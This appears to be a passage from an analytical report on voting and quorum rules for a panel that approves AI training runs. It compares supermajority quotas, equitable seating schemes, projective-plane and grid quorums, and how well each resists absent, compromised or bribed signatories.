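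Nitzan and Paroush (1984) study how large a supermajority should be when a group's members want the same thing but may judge the facts differently. The best threshold depends on the prior bias toward the status quo, the members' ability and the size of the group. A simple version of the calculation assumes that a run is as likely to be acceptable as not before anyone votes, and that each signatory independently judges it correctly 80 percent of the time. Each approval then multiplies the odds that the run is acceptable by four, and each refusal divides them by four. If a wrongful approval is fifty times as bad as a wrongful refusal, the panel should approve when the odds are better than fifty to one. A lead of three votes gives odds of 64 to one, so the right quota is nine of fifteen. If a wrongful approval is a thousand times as bad, the right quota is ten.

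The quota must be much higher when signatories are less reliable. If each is right only 60 percent of the time, the quota for a cost ratio of fifty rises from nine to thirteen. For a ratio of a thousand, even fifteen approvals are not enough, because they bring the odds to only about 440 to one.

On the same assumptions, a five-of-fifteen quota looks very hard to defend. With 80 percent accuracy, five approvals and ten refusals mean odds of about a thousand to one against the run. Approving it would make sense only if a wrongful refusal were more than a thousand times as harmful as a wrongful approval, or if nearly all proposed runs were known beforehand to be acceptable.

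But the small quorum was originally meant for when people are ill or away, and an absent signatory has not judged the run to be dangerous. Five approvals and no refusals give odds of a thousand to one *in favor*, provided that the absences are unrelated to the merits of the run. A rule that counts only signatures cannot distinguish absence from refusal. The panel could record refusals as well, and require five more approvals than refusals. Five people could then approve a run while the others were away, but not over their objections. The smallest coalition that could approve a run when everyone else refused would have ten members.

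Designers may also favor an even-handed rule for poor reasons. *Preventing the Tyranny of the Majority* reports an experiment in which people chose a voting rule for a change to the status quo before they knew how much they would gain or lose. The efficient threshold is higher when opponents are likely to feel more strongly. Participants raised the threshold when opponents had more to lose, but they stayed too close to balanced rules, which left minorities with too little protection and caused substantial losses overall. The experiment concerned differing interests, whereas signatories may disagree mainly about facts, so it suggests at most that an eight-of-fifteen rule can look fairer than it is.

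### Reasons for treating both outcomes alike

Refusing a run can also be a mistake. The model might have helped find a new drug, or might have been safer than the older model people will keep using instead. If the panel considers only the harm an approved run could do, it will set the quota too high.

Goodin and List report a long-standing complaint about supermajority rules, that the status quo prevails even when it could not win a supermajority itself. If a training run needs ten of a panel's fifteen votes and the panel splits seven for and eight against, neither side has ten votes, yet the run is refused. Goodin and List argue that this advantage is arbitrary unless there is a good reason to make refusal the default. Civil courts treat the two sides alike for this reason and decide on the balance of probabilities.

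Przeworski objects that supermajority rules protect the status quo, whether good or bad. At the end of the twentieth century, about 80 percent of representative institutions gave it similar protection through a second chamber with a say in legislation, an outside body or official with a veto, or both. Przeworski cites evidence that countries with neither, such as Sweden, are no more likely to violate rights or adopt capricious policies. Przeworski thinks property owners are the minority that gains most from these protections. A high quota for approving new AI training runs would similarly protect developers whose models are already on the market.

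This objection has less force if the designer separates the default from the status quo. For a model already in use, the status quo is that it keeps running, so requiring ten signatures to withdraw it would protect the model. Permissions could instead expire after a fixed period, so that old models had to meet the same quota as new ones. Przeworski observes that a supermajority rule does not logically have to favor the status quo, but knows of no rule that favors change over it. Expiring permissions would come close to such a rule, since a model already in use would have to stop unless enough signatories renewed its approval.

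## Equal roles without interchangeable votes

A designer who wants a neutral rule and a quorum below half has to give up anonymity, but does not have to give anyone an extra vote. Bartholdi and colleagues give the example of elections by district, as in India or the United Kingdom. If two voters in different districts swap their votes, a different party may win the most seats, so their votes are not interchangeable. But if the districts are the same size, neither voter has a better position.

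### Nine signatories in three groups

Suppose nine signatories, numbered 1 to 9, sit in three groups: 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. Each group decides by majority, and the panel follows the majority of the groups. Signatories 1 to 5 approve a run and 6 to 9 refuse it, so the panel approves it. If 5 and 9 then swap votes, the panel refuses the run, although five signatories still approve it.

| | Approvals in group 1–3 | Approvals in group 4–6 | Approvals in group 7–9 | Result |
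|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the swap | 3 | 2 | 0 | Approved |
| After the swap | 3 | 1 | 1 | Refused |

Five signatories approve in both cases, but the result changes, so the rule is not anonymous. If everyone votes yes or no, the rule meets May's other conditions, because reversing every vote reverses the result and changing a no to a yes never turns approval into rejection. Four signatories, such as 1, 2, 4 and 5, can outvote the other five.

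Every seat still has the same role. Signatories 1 and 2 can trade places without changing any result, because they belong to the same group. Whole groups can trade places too, with 1 taking 4's seat, 2 taking 5's and 3 taking 6's, because the rule treats the groups alike. Combining these moves can take any signatory to any seat.

In symbols, a relabelling σ moves each signatory i's vote to seat σ(i), which turns a list of votes v into a new list v^σ. The relabelling preserves the results of a rule f if f(v^σ) = f(v) for every v. The rule is equitable if, for any two signatories i and j, some relabelling that preserves results has σ(i) = j. Mathematicians call a set of relabellings with this property transitive.

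Nine signatories can be relabeled in 9!, or 362,880, ways, and anonymity requires that all of them preserve results. Under the rule with three groups, only 1,296 do, because each group's members can be ordered in six ways and so can the groups themselves (6 × 6 × 6 × 6). Nine of these are enough for equal roles. If the seats stand in a circle in the order 1, 4, 7, 2, 5, 8, 3, 6, 9, every rotation preserves results, and any seat can be moved to any other by one of the nine rotations.

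### Choosing a seat and choosing a seating plan

Institutions usually write their rules before they know who will serve, so Bartholdi and colleagues separate the seats from the people who fill them. A new member of a committee with a powerful chair would want to know whether they were being offered the chair's seat. On the panel of nine, a new member has no reason to prefer one seat over another, even if an adversary then assigns everyone else's seats.

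The same member may care a great deal about the whole seating plan. The 362,880 ways of seating nine people produce 280 different voting rules (362,880 divided by 1,296), one for each way of dividing the people into three groups. Each of these rules can arise with a given member in any of the nine seats. Members of an equitable panel are therefore indifferent between seats, and members of an anonymous panel are also indifferent between seating plans.

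### Equal roles for pairs and larger sets

On the panel of nine, some pairs of signatories have different roles from others. Signatories 1 and 2 can decide their group's vote by agreeing, but 1 and 4 cannot decide any group's vote by themselves. No relabelling of the signatories that preserves results can therefore put 1 and 2 in the places of 1 and 4.

Bartholdi and colleagues call a rule k-equitable if such a relabelling can move any ordered list of k signatories into the places of any other such list. With k = 1 this is the equality of single seats, and with k = n, the size of the panel, it is May's anonymity. They prove that simple majority is the only neutral and positively responsive rule that is 2-equitable for almost all panel sizes, meaning that the share of sizes for which this holds approaches 100 percent as the sizes grow. There are many exceptions among small panels, including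 those with 7, 13 and 31 signatories.

Fifteen is also an exception. Each member gets a different binary label from 0001 to 1111. For any choice of one or more of the four digit positions, the members whose labels have an even number of 1s in those positions form a coalition of seven. There are fifteen such coalitions, and any two share three members. A unanimous coalition gets its way, and the majority decides when no coalition is unanimous. Every pair of members then has the same role, yet a coalition of seven can still approve a run against the other eight.

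Simple majority is the only neutral and positively responsive rule that is 6-equitable, whatever the panel's size, and above 24 members k = 4 is enough. The proof relies on the fact that only two collections of relabellings can move any six members into any other six places. One contains every relabelling, and the other contains only those made up of an even number of swaps. Under either collection, a minority can't have the power to decide. If members 1 to 7 of a panel of fifteen could decide, swapping 1 with 15, 2 with 14 and so on up to 7 with 9 would give members 9 to 15 the same power. (Seven swaps is an odd number, but also swapping 1 with 2 makes it even without changing who is in either coalition.) The two coalitions have no member in common, so they could demand opposite results.

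A neutral rule with a quorum below half therefore gives some sets of members more power than others of the same size, even though no single member has more power than another.

The fact about sets of six depends on the classification of finite simple groups, a list of the building blocks of every finite system of symmetries. According to Harper's *Permutation groups, derangements and connections* (2026), mathematicians announced the proof in 1983 but closed its last gap only in 2004. The original is about 15,000 pages long, spread over more than 500 articles. On October 26, 2026, the company Axiom Math released a complete version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the result about voting no longer depends on a proof that hardly anyone could have read in full. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced some 43 million lines in 24 days (*Formalizing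 the Enormous Theorem*, 2026). In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in one of the published arguments, which they avoided by taking another route.

### Equal power as a test

Another test of equality is how often each member's vote decides the result. The Banzhaf index is the probability that a member's vote is decisive if everyone else votes by coin toss. On the panel of nine, a member's vote decides their group's position if the two groupmates disagree, which has probability 1/2. The group's position decides the result if the other two groups disagree, which also has probability 1/2. Each member's index is therefore 1/4. Under simple majority it would be slightly higher, about 27 percent, which is the probability that the other eight split four to four.

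A member's Shapley-Shubik index is the probability that their signature completes an approving coalition when the members sign one after another in random order. The indices add up to 1, so on a panel of nine members with equal power, each has an index of 1/9.

Every equitable rule gives its members equal power on both indices, but some rules that are not equitable do so too. *Voting Rules that are Unbiased but not Transitive-Symmetric* (Bhatnagar, 2020) constructs non-equitable rules that are "unbiased", meaning that all members are equally likely to be decisive whenever everyone votes independently with the same probability of approving, whatever that probability is. This condition suits an approval panel better than assuming that each member has a one-half chance of approving, since reviewers might approve 90 percent of the runs they see.

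*Existence of Fair Resolute Voting Rules* (Dhar, Mittal and Thomas, 2026) gives an example with nine members and nine coalitions of four, every two of which overlap. If everyone in a coalition agrees, their choice wins. Otherwise the majority decides. Each member belongs to exactly four coalitions, which makes the rule unbiased. But member 4 belongs to three of member 1's four coalitions, while no colleague belongs to more than two of member 2's. Member 1 therefore depends more heavily on a single colleague than member 2 does, even though the two have equal power.

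Another advantage of equality of roles over the power tests is that it requires no assumption about how people vote. The Banzhaf index and the definition of an unbiased rule treat votes as independent, but reviewers who have read the same safety report will often make the same mistake. The Shapley-Shubik index assumes that every order of signing is equally likely, but some members may usually sign early and others late.

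### Panels with an even number of members

An odd panel on which everyone votes can always use simple majority. On an even panel, anonymity and neutrality force a tie when the votes split evenly, as in the proof of May's theorem. Replacing anonymity with a weaker kind of equality can remove these ties, but only for some panel sizes.

In February 2026, Dhar and colleagues determined which panel sizes allow members equal power. They considered neutral rules that never tie and under which added support for an option never hurts it. Rules with equal Shapley-Shubik power exist for every panel of two or more members, except when the size is a power of two. Unbiased rules exist for the same sizes. Rules with equal Banzhaf power exist for every size except 2, 4 and 8, so a panel of sixteen can have equal Banzhaf power but not equal Shapley-Shubik power.

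A panel of four shows why no unbiased rule works when a panel's size is a power of two. Four people form six pairs. Whenever two members approve and two refuse, exactly one of the two pairs wins, so three of the six pairs are winning pairs. An unbiased rule must put every member in the same number of winning pairs, but three pairs have six places, which is one and a half for each member. In general, the number of winning halves that include each member must equal a quarter of the number of possible halves of the panel. This is a whole number unless the panel's size is a power of two.

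For a panel of six the number is five, and an example in Harper's survey achieves it. Five members sit in a ring and one sits in the middle. Any four or more members who agree win. In a three-to-three split, the winning side consists of either the middle member and two adjacent ring members, or two adjacent ring members and the ring member opposite them. The middle member has exactly the same role as the other five, even though the seat looks special.

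Equal roles are harder to arrange than equal power. Suppose a relabelling preserves results and moves the members in cycles that each have an even number of people. Every second person in each cycle together make up half the panel, and the relabelling moves this half into the places of the other half. The two halves must then both win or both lose, which a neutral rule without ties does not allow. Harper shows that an equitable rule of this kind exists for an even panel exactly when some transitive group of relabellings contains none whose cycles are all even.

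Isbell (1960), in *Homogeneous games. II*, conjectured that repeatedly doubling any odd number eventually gives only panel sizes with no equitable rule of this kind. According to Harper, the conjecture was still open as of November 2026, though mathematicians have settled it for the odd numbers 1 and 3. No power of two from 2 upward has such a rule, and of the panels of 6, 12, 24, 48 and so on, only the panel of 6 does. At least one size in the series 28, 56, 112 and so on has an equitable rule, so not all multiples of four are ruled out.

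A designer could choose an odd number of members, but a resignation would make it even. If a panel of fifteen loses a member, the remaining fourteen can still have equal roles under a neutral rule without ties. If a panel of thirteen loses one, the remaining twelve cannot, though they can have equal power. If a panel of seventeen loses one, no unbiased rule is possible for the remaining sixteen. The panel could then count an even split as a refusal, which gives up neutrality. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (Xia, 2022) proposes another approach, which keeps anonymity and neutrality on every list of votes where both are possible. For a yes-or-no vote, that means giving up one of them only when the votes split evenly.

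### Does it matter who shares a group?

Equal roles do not guarantee equal influence once people fill the seats. On the panel of nine, member 1 can change the group's position only if members 2 and 3 disagree. If 2 and 3 work for the same institution and always vote together, member 1 never affects the outcome. Under simple majority, member 1 would still decide the outcome whenever the other eight split evenly. Bartholdi and colleagues claim only that the seats are equal before members know how the others will vote, and accept that some may want a different seat afterwards. A member left without influence may well have reason to object to how the seats were assigned, though not to the rule itself.

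That person has considerable power. If five of the nine members favor a run, 220 of the 280 seating plans lead to approval and 60 to refusal. If only four favor it, 60 plans still lead to approval, because they put two supporters in each of two groups. Someone who knows how the members lean can choose one of these plans, much as a party gerrymanders electoral districts. On a panel of fifteen in five groups of three, six well-placed supporters can defeat nine opponents. Bartholdi and colleagues treat manipulation as a separate question from equality, which is reasonable for a definition, but a designer has to address both.

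The obvious remedy is to draw the seats by lot. With four supporters out of nine, the chance of approval falls from certainty under a rigged plan to 60 in 280, or about 21 percent. On the panel of fifteen, the chance under a random plan is about 5 percent with six supporters and 29 percent with seven. If the panel draws the seats afresh after every vote, it also recovers a form of anonymity, because the chance of approval then depends only on how many members approve and swapping two votes doesn't change it.

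With a fresh draw, a run that five of nine members support would fail about one time in five through bad luck, and its developer would have good reason to complain. The developer of a run with four supporters could apply repeatedly, and would have a slightly better than even chance of passing at least once in three draws. The panel would therefore have to keep the same seating for any repeat application. The draw also defeats much of the purpose of a small quorum, since nobody can tell whether four signatures are enough until the draw takes place.

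Drawing the seats by lot once, at the start of a fixed term, avoids most of these problems because everyone knows which signatures are needed and nobody has chosen the groups. But members with unhelpful groupmates are stuck with them until the next draw, and a lobbyist has the whole term to study the plan. Lots are also unsuitable if the groups are supposed to be institutions, as in the nested rules that protect against collusion.

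An equitable rule is also harder to explain than a count of votes. If five members lose to four because of how their votes were spread across groups, that explanation may not satisfy them or the public. District elections show that people can accept such results, but voters have had a long time to get used to them.

### States that want a veto

The strongest states may reject equal roles and demand vetoes. Belfield expects the United States to keep the final decision in any joint project with its allies. If roles are equal, one member can have a veto only if every member has one.

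In the UN Security Council, by contrast, voting power is unequal because the five permanent members hold vetoes. If nobody abstains, the Shapley-Shubik index gives each permanent member about 19.6 percent of the power and each of the other ten members about 0.19 percent, a ratio of about 105 to 1. On the Banzhaf index, the ratio is about 10 to 1. Both indices show that the permanent members have more power, but the ratios differ about tenfold, so the indices are more useful for checking that members are equal than for measuring how unequal they are.

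A veto on an approval panel would protect a state less than a veto on the Security Council does. The Council takes no action when its members fail to agree, so a permanent member can shield itself from sanctions by voting against them. A training run, however, cannot start until the panel agrees, so a veto would let a state block its rivals' runs but not get its own approved. A state that mainly fears interference with its own developers would stay out of the scheme unless it could approve runs alone.

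Large states could argue more convincingly that giving each state one seat treats the people they represent unequally, because a citizen of a small state then has far more influence than a citizen of a large one. Bartholdi and colleagues mention a remedy that Lionel Penrose proposed in 1946, which is to give each representative a weight equal to the square root of the population represented and decide by majority. A state with a hundred times its neighbor's population would then have ten times the weight. Others have since suggested such weights for the Council of the European Union. These weights make the signatories' roles unequal, but they don't give any state a veto merely for being powerful.

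A designer who has to give some members a veto can still keep roles equal within each class of member, as the Security Council does among its five permanent members and among its ten others. Alternatively, the signatories could be independent scientific and technical bodies rather than states. Equal roles would be easier to defend among them, but governments would have to accept decisions by people they do not control.

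## How small overlapping quorums can be

Under a neutral rule, any two coalitions that can approve a proposal must share a member, and Bartholdi and colleagues show that this condition is also sufficient. Given any list of groups of signatories in which every two groups share a member, a designer can build a neutral and positively responsive rule under which each listed group gets its way when its members agree.

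### Falling back on the majority

If every member of a listed group votes the same way, that group's choice wins. If no listed group is unanimous, the majority of the whole panel decides.

Two listed groups can never require opposite results, because the member they share would have to vote both ways. Reversing every vote also reverses the result, whether a unanimous listed group or the majority decided it, so the rule is neutral.

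To check responsiveness, suppose the result is an approval or a tie, and one member then moves toward approval. No listed group was united for refusal before the move, and the move cannot unite one for refusal. If a listed group is now united for approval, the run is approved. If none is, the majority decides both before and after the move, and the member's move breaks the tie or adds to the lead, so the run is approved.

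For members to have equal roles, the list of groups must also look the same from every seat. The simplest way to do this is to seat the panel in a circle, pick one group and list all its rotations. The fallback keeps roles equal because a majority count treats everyone alike.

The drawback is that a listed minority can override the majority. If three members of a panel of seven form a listed group and approve a run, the other four cannot stop it. The three prevail because their group is listed, even if they are no better informed or more expert than the other four.

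### A rule for seven seats

Seven seats are numbered 0 to 6 around a circle. Moving each member of the group {1, 2, 4} one seat along gives {2, 3, 5}. Repeating the move gives {3, 4, 6}, {4, 5, 0}, {5, 6, 1}, {6, 0, 2} and {0, 1, 3}, then returns to {1, 2, 4}.

Any two of these groups share exactly one member. Counting clockwise, seat 2 is one step from seat 1, seat 4 is two steps from seat 2, and seat 4 is three steps from seat 1. In reverse order, the same pairs are six, five and four steps apart. Each distance from one to six occurs exactly once, so rotating the group by one to six seats puts exactly one member on a seat that the original group occupies.

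Seven people can form 35 groups of three. Seven of these, the listed groups, can approve a run against the other four members, whereas no group of three can do so under simple majority. Seven people can also form 35 groups of four. Adding any one of the other four members to a listed group makes a group of four that can approve, which gives 7 × 4 = 28 such groups. None is counted twice, because any two listed groups have five members between them. For each of the other seven groups of four, the three remaining members are themselves a listed group, so if they refuse, the run fails even though four members approve. For example, if seats 0, 3, 5 and 6 approve, seats 1, 2 and 4 can block the run. Any five members can approve a run.

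If all seven members vote yes or no, one side always contains a listed group, so the majority fallback matters only when somebody abstains. Larger panels need it even when everyone votes. Hoffman and Richardson studied voting games built from lists of this kind in *Block Design Games* (1961) and found that many are not "strong", meaning that the panel can split so that neither side contains a winning group. With thirteen seats and the rotations of {0, 1, 3, 9}, this happens if seats 1, 3, 4, 9, 10 and 12 approve and the other seven refuse. The seven are a majority, so the run is refused.

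### Rows and columns

Suppose five institutions each send one specialist in each of five fields, for a total of 25 signatories. They can be arranged in a grid, with a row for each institution and a column for each field. Under the rule that Bartholdi and colleagues call cross-committee consensus, a training run is approved if everyone in at least one row and one column approves. It is refused if everyone in at least one row and one column refuses, and otherwise the majority decides.

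If a panel's members are arranged in a grid, approval can require everyone in one row and one column. Any two such groups overlap because the row in one crosses the column in the other. A row and a column have one person in common, so on a square panel of n members the group has 2√n − 1 members, or nine on a panel of 25. The grid can also be a rectangle. Fifteen people in three rows of five need 5 + 3 − 1 = 7 approvals, one fewer than a majority. Nine people in a square need five, the same as a majority.

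This rule is easier to defend than most because it requires agreement from two meaningful groups, a whole institution and a whole profession. But if the profession is computer security, the only biologist who has to agree is the one from the approving institution. The run could go ahead even if the other four biologists on the panel refused because they think the model would help someone make a weapon. If every field's concerns matter, the designer should require some support from every column, which is a different rule with larger coalitions.

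### The longest run of neighbors

The rows-and-columns rule depends on how the number of members factorizes, but the longest-run rule works for any number. Members sit in a circle, and the side with the longest unbroken block of neighbors wins. If the two sides' longest blocks tie, the majority decides.

In a circle of n seats, let k be √n rounded up to a whole number. A coalition of k neighbors plus every k-th seat around the rest of the circle has at most 2k − 1 people. It can approve because the opponents' blocks have at most k − 1 members, so the k neighbors win. For fifteen seats k is 4, so seven people are enough, and a careful choice needs only six. Seats 0, 1, 2, 3, 7 and 11 work because they split the other nine members into three blocks of three.

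Bartholdi and colleagues define the rule slightly differently, letting the majority decide whenever two blocks tie for longest, even if both are on the same side. On a panel of 36, this can make a run fail because it gained support. Suppose seats 0 to 6, 12, 18, 24 and 30 approve. Their block of seven is the longest, so the run passes with eleven approvals. If seats 13 to 17 also approve, seats 12 to 18 form a second block of seven, so the majority decides and the run fails by twenty votes to sixteen. Comparing the longest approving block with the longest opposing block avoids this problem.

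The rule proves that small coalitions are possible for every panel size, but few people would want to be governed by it. Nobody could give the public a good reason why four neighbors should count for more than four people sitting apart.

### Majorities of majorities

On the panel of nine in three groups of three, four members can approve a run by winning two groups two to one. Adding another layer gives a panel of 27 in three divisions of nine, where approval takes four people in each of two divisions, or eight in all. With 81 members it takes sixteen. Each new layer triples the panel but only doubles the number needed to approve, so that number grows as n^(log 2/log 3), or about n^0.63, where n is the size of the panel.

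Bartholdi and colleagues prove that no nested majority rule with equal roles can have smaller quorums than one that divides each body into three parts. If each body divides into d parts, a majority needs at least (d + 1)/2 of them, and three parts give the smallest quorum for a given number of members. On small panels this rule needs fewer votes than the rows-and-columns rule, with four against five for nine members and 16 against 17 for 81. For 729 members it needs more, with 64 against 53.

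A realistic panel could use at most two layers. Fifteen people can approve a run with six signatures, whether they are split into five groups of three or three groups of five. Twenty-five people in five groups of five need nine signatures, the same number as with rows and columns.

### Why no coalition can be smaller than √n

By the averaging argument, a × b ≥ n for every rule with equal roles. Under a neutral rule, b is never larger than a, so a² ≥ n, which means a is at least √n.

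If the members are arranged in a circle and the rule treats all rotations alike, the limit is slightly higher. Let S be a smallest approving coalition, with a members from a panel of n. Every rotation of S is also an approving coalition and must overlap with S, so every clockwise distance from 1 to n − 1 must occur between two members of S. S has a(a − 1) ordered pairs of different members, so a(a − 1) ≥ n − 1. On a panel of fifteen, four members give at most twelve of the fourteen distances needed. Five members are enough, for example {0, 1, 2, 6, 9} with the panel numbered from 0 to 14.

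So a neutral rule with equal roles can let five signatories out of fifteen approve a run against the other ten. Unlike the five-of-fifteen quota, this rule gives that power to only fifteen of the 3,003 possible groups of five, and it also lets each of those groups block a run that the other ten signatories support.

Mathematicians call a set that covers every distance a difference basis. In *Difference bases in cyclic groups*, Banakh and Gavrylkiv (2017) computed the smallest one for every circle of up to 100 seats. They also proved that a circle of n seats never needs more than 1.5√n members, which improves on the general constructions above. A circle of 25 seats needs a group of only six, such as {0, 1, 2, 6, 10, 13}, while the row-and-column construction needs nine.

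### Projective planes

A group is as small as possible when it covers each distance exactly once, as {1, 2, 4} does on the panel of seven. Then a(a − 1) = n − 1, so if q is a − 1, the panel has n = q² + q + 1 members and the coalition has q + 1. In 1938 James Singer proved that such a group exists whenever q is a prime number or a power of a prime. Taking q as 2, 3, 4 and 5 gives panels of 7, 13, 21 and 31, with coalitions of 3, 4, 5 and 6.

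The construction comes from geometry. In ordinary space, any two different planes through a given point meet in a line through that point. Each line through the point stands for a signatory, and each plane through it stands for a listed group made up of the lines in that plane. Any two groups therefore share exactly one signatory. Ordinary space has infinitely many such lines, but the same geometry works with coordinates from a finite number system with q elements, which gives q² + q + 1 signatories in total and q + 1 in each group. Mathematicians call this pattern a projective plane.

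These rules give every member the same role, and every pair of members the same role. Bartholdi and colleagues also prove that when the number of members, n, is one more than a prime power, some rules give every three members the same role, with coalitions of at most 6√n log n members. This bound is of no use to a real panel, because it is more than half the membership until the panel has about 13,000 members.

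Many panel sizes have no plane. A panel of 43 would need one with q = 6, which the Bruck-Ryser theorem rules out. Banakh and Gavrylkiv calculated that a circle of 43 needs a group of eight, instead of the seven that a plane would allow. The loss is small, so a designer has little reason to choose a panel's size just to get a plane.

### What a panel would save

The table compares these coalitions with a simple majority. The last column shows how many signatures are enough under the circular rule, no matter who signs.

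| Seats | Simple majority | Coalition under a named construction | Smallest coalition from rotating one group | Enough under that rotating rule, whoever signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 3 (projective plane) | 3 | 5 |
| 9 | 5 | 4 (nested majorities), 5 (rows and columns) | 4 | 6 |
| 13 | 7 | 4 (projective plane) | 4 | 10 |
| 15 | 8 | 6 (nested majorities or longest run) | 5 | 11 |
| 21 | 11 | 5 (projective plane) | 5 | 17 |
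| 25 | 13 | 9 (rows and columns) | 6 | 20 |
| 100 | 51 | 19 (rows and columns) | 12 | 89 |

A quorum of about the square root of the panel's size needs far fewer signatures than a majority on a panel of a hundred, but an approval panel is more likely to have between seven and twenty-five members. The smaller quorum saves one signature on a panel of seven and at most three on a panel of fifteen. It also has to be made up of particular members. On a panel of thirteen, only 13 of the 715 possible groups of four can approve a run, which is fewer than 2 percent.

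If signatures arrive in random order, small quorums do not reduce the average number needed for approval. On the panel of seven, the third signature completes an approving coalition in 20 percent of orders, the fourth in 60 percent and the fifth in 20 percent. The average is four, the same as under simple majority. This holds for every neutral rule on an odd panel, provided that an extra signature never turns an approval into a refusal and missing signatures count as refusals. Under such a rule, a group can approve exactly when the rest of the panel cannot. So whenever a group of three gains the power to approve, the other four members together lose it, which keeps the average at four, or (n + 1)/2 on a panel of n members.

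Absences make the comparison worse for small groups. If all seven members of a panel would approve the run, and each is available 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, the panel can collect enough signatures 96.7 percent of the time under simple majority and 94.9 percent under the rule with groups of three. The figure is lower because the rule lets seven groups of three approve but prevents seven groups of four from approving, and any particular four members are four times as likely to be the only ones available as the other three. On a panel of thirteen, the chance of not collecting enough signatures rises from 0.7 percent under simple majority to 2.1 percent under the small-group rule.

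This undercuts the original reason for wanting a small quorum, which was that overseers travel and fall ill. A five-of-fifteen quota helps with absences because any five people will do, but it isn't neutral. A neutral rule with small listed groups helps only if someone can choose whom to ask and those people are available. The benefit is then a lighter workload, which is also why computer scientists became interested in these groups.

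### The same square root in computer networks

According to Vukolić's *The Origin of Quorum Systems*, parliaments had quorums long before computers did, and arguably inspired their use in computing. In computing, a quorum system is a list of groups of machines, every two of which overlap. If one program writes new data to every machine in one group, another program that reads from every machine in any other group will reach at least one machine with the new data.

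*A √N Algorithm for Mutual Exclusion in Decentralized Systems* (Maekawa, 1985) uses small overlapping groups to ensure that only one machine at a time can use a shared resource. Each machine is assigned a group and must get permission from everyone in it. A machine that has given permission makes later requests wait until the first machine has finished. Since any two groups overlap, two machines can never hold full permission at once.

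Maekawa wanted the machines to share the work equally. All permission groups had to be the same size, so that every machine sent the same number of requests, and every machine had to belong to the same number of groups. These conditions led Maekawa to projective planes, with N = K(K − 1) + 1 machines in groups of K, and to rows and columns for other sizes. When few machines were competing, a network of 13 needed 9 messages for each use of the resource, compared with 24 if every machine had to be asked. A network of 381 needed 57 instead of 760.

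Overlap can also cause a deadlock. In Maekawa's example, machines 7, 8 and 11 each hold some of the permissions they need while waiting for one that another of them holds. The remedy is to give earlier requests priority and make machines with later requests hand back their permissions. A panel that rations computing power could deadlock in the same way if three developers each had some of the signatures they needed and the remaining signatories had already signed for a rival. The panel would need a rule for withdrawing signatures before a run starts.

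*The Load, Capacity and Availability of Quorum Systems* (Naor and Wool, 1998) defines the load of a quorum system as the share of requests that its busiest machine must handle when requests are spread over the groups as evenly as possible. Let m be the size of the smallest group. Every request uses at least m of the n machines, so the busiest machine handles at least m/n of the requests. Because every group overlaps with the smallest one, every request also uses at least one of that group's m machines, so one of them handles at least 1/m of the requests. The product of m/n and 1/m is 1/n, so the larger of the two, and therefore the load, is at least 1/√n for any choice of groups.

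For an approval panel, load means reviewing work. If thirteen signatories decide by majority, each must review at least 54 percent of applications on average. With groups of four taking turns, each reviews 31 percent. If each person can review ten applications a year, the panel could approve 32 a year instead of 18. This assumes all four reviewers approve. When one objects, the application has to go to other members, and much of the reduction in work is lost.

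Computer scientists also found that systems with small quorums tolerate failures poorly. In Vukolić's comparison, majorities have the best availability when each machine works more than half the time, while projective planes and simple grids become almost certain to fail as they grow. In a large grid, almost every row contains a broken machine. Naor and Wool designed more elaborate systems that combine a load near 1/√n with high availability, including one based on paths across a grid.

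*Read-Write Quorum Systems Made Practical* (Whittaker, Charapko and colleagues, 2021) reports that production systems usually use majority quorums because they are simple and tolerate faults, despite their poor throughput. Some working software does support smaller quorums. Apache ZooKeeper's *Introduction to hierarchical quorums* shows how to set up nine servers in three groups of three and require a majority in a majority of the groups, so that four servers are enough. This is the same as the nested rule for nine signatories.

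### When the members are people

In Maekawa's system, a machine withholds permission only because it is busy, and it will grant the request later. A signatory may withhold approval because the run seems dangerous, and asking again should not change the answer. Maekawa's system needs no majority fallback because no group of machines ever votes to refuse a request. An approval panel has to decide what happens when a listed group approves and most of the other signatories object. Under the neutral rules above, the listed group overrides them.

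Overlap between quorums works automatically among machines, because the program stops a machine from giving permission to two users at once, whereas on a panel somebody has to stop the shared signatory from signing for two rival runs. If two quorums share only one signatory, their overlap gives no protection when that person is compromised.

Unequal roles also matter less among machines than on a panel. When the number of machines does not fit a projective plane, Maekawa trims a larger plane and accepts that some machines will do a little more work. Cutting the seven-seat design to five leaves two groups with two members and three with three, and some machines belong to more groups than others. On a panel, two pairs of people could then approve a run, while other pairs could not. Maekawa also handles a failed machine by letting another take over its role, which on a panel would give one signatory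 two seats.

Finally, a developer can choose which group to approach. A computer contacts its assigned group or the nearest one, but a developer who knows the seating plan can look for the listed group most likely to agree. With thirteen seats there are thirteen groups of four to try, and only one has to approve the run. If the panel wants the lighter workload without giving developers this choice, it should assign the reviewing group by lot and send any application on which that group disagrees to the full panel for a majority vote.

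## Stopping a few people or institutions from approving alone

If any five of fifteen signatories can approve a training run, anyone who controls five of them can approve it too. Under any approval rule, a group whose signatures are sufficient can act without anyone else's agreement. Requiring fewer signatures therefore also reduces the number of people who must conspire to approve a run, even if all signatories have equal roles.

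A compromised signatory might sign anything, because they have been bribed, coerced or hacked, or because they have come to serve the company they are supposed to judge. Let c be the number of compromised signatories that a design must withstand. They could be any c people on the panel, so no group of that size may be an approving coalition, and a must be at least c + 1. A plain quota of c + 1 is enough to achieve this. For example, five-of-fifteen withstands any four compromised signatories, and no arrangement of special groups can do so with fewer than five signatures.

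Weaker symmetry therefore has no advantage if the only aim is to stop c people from approving alone. It helps when approving coalitions must overlap or when some members are likely to be compromised together.

A quota of c + 1 leaves little margin for error. If four of fifteen signatories are compromised, they need only one honest colleague to approve a dangerous run by mistake. Ensuring that honest signers outnumber compromised ones in every approval requires 2c + 1 signatures, or nine when c is 4.

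Compromised signatories can also refuse to approve anything. This doesn't start a dangerous run, but a developer might well pay a few signatories to hold up a rival. To prevent this, b must also be at least c + 1. A t-of-n quota meets both requirements if t is between c + 1 and n − c, inclusive. On a panel of fifteen, c can therefore be as high as seven, but only with a quota of eight.

### Random and targeted compromise

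Suppose 25 signatories sit in five rows and five columns, and the nine people in any one row and one column can together approve a run. There are 25 such groups among the 2,042,975 possible groups of nine. If nine signatories were compromised at random, the chance that they could approve a run would be about 1 in 82,000, whereas under a nine-of-25 quota any nine could approve it.

A briber who has read the rule can choose a row and a column and approach the nine people in them, rather than picking people at random. Under simple majority, the briber would have to buy thirteen. Five incorruptible people, one in each row, would stop the briber from buying any of the 25 groups, because each group includes a whole row. The briber would then need a majority. But the designer doesn't know in advance who is incorruptible, and a briber may find out by asking.

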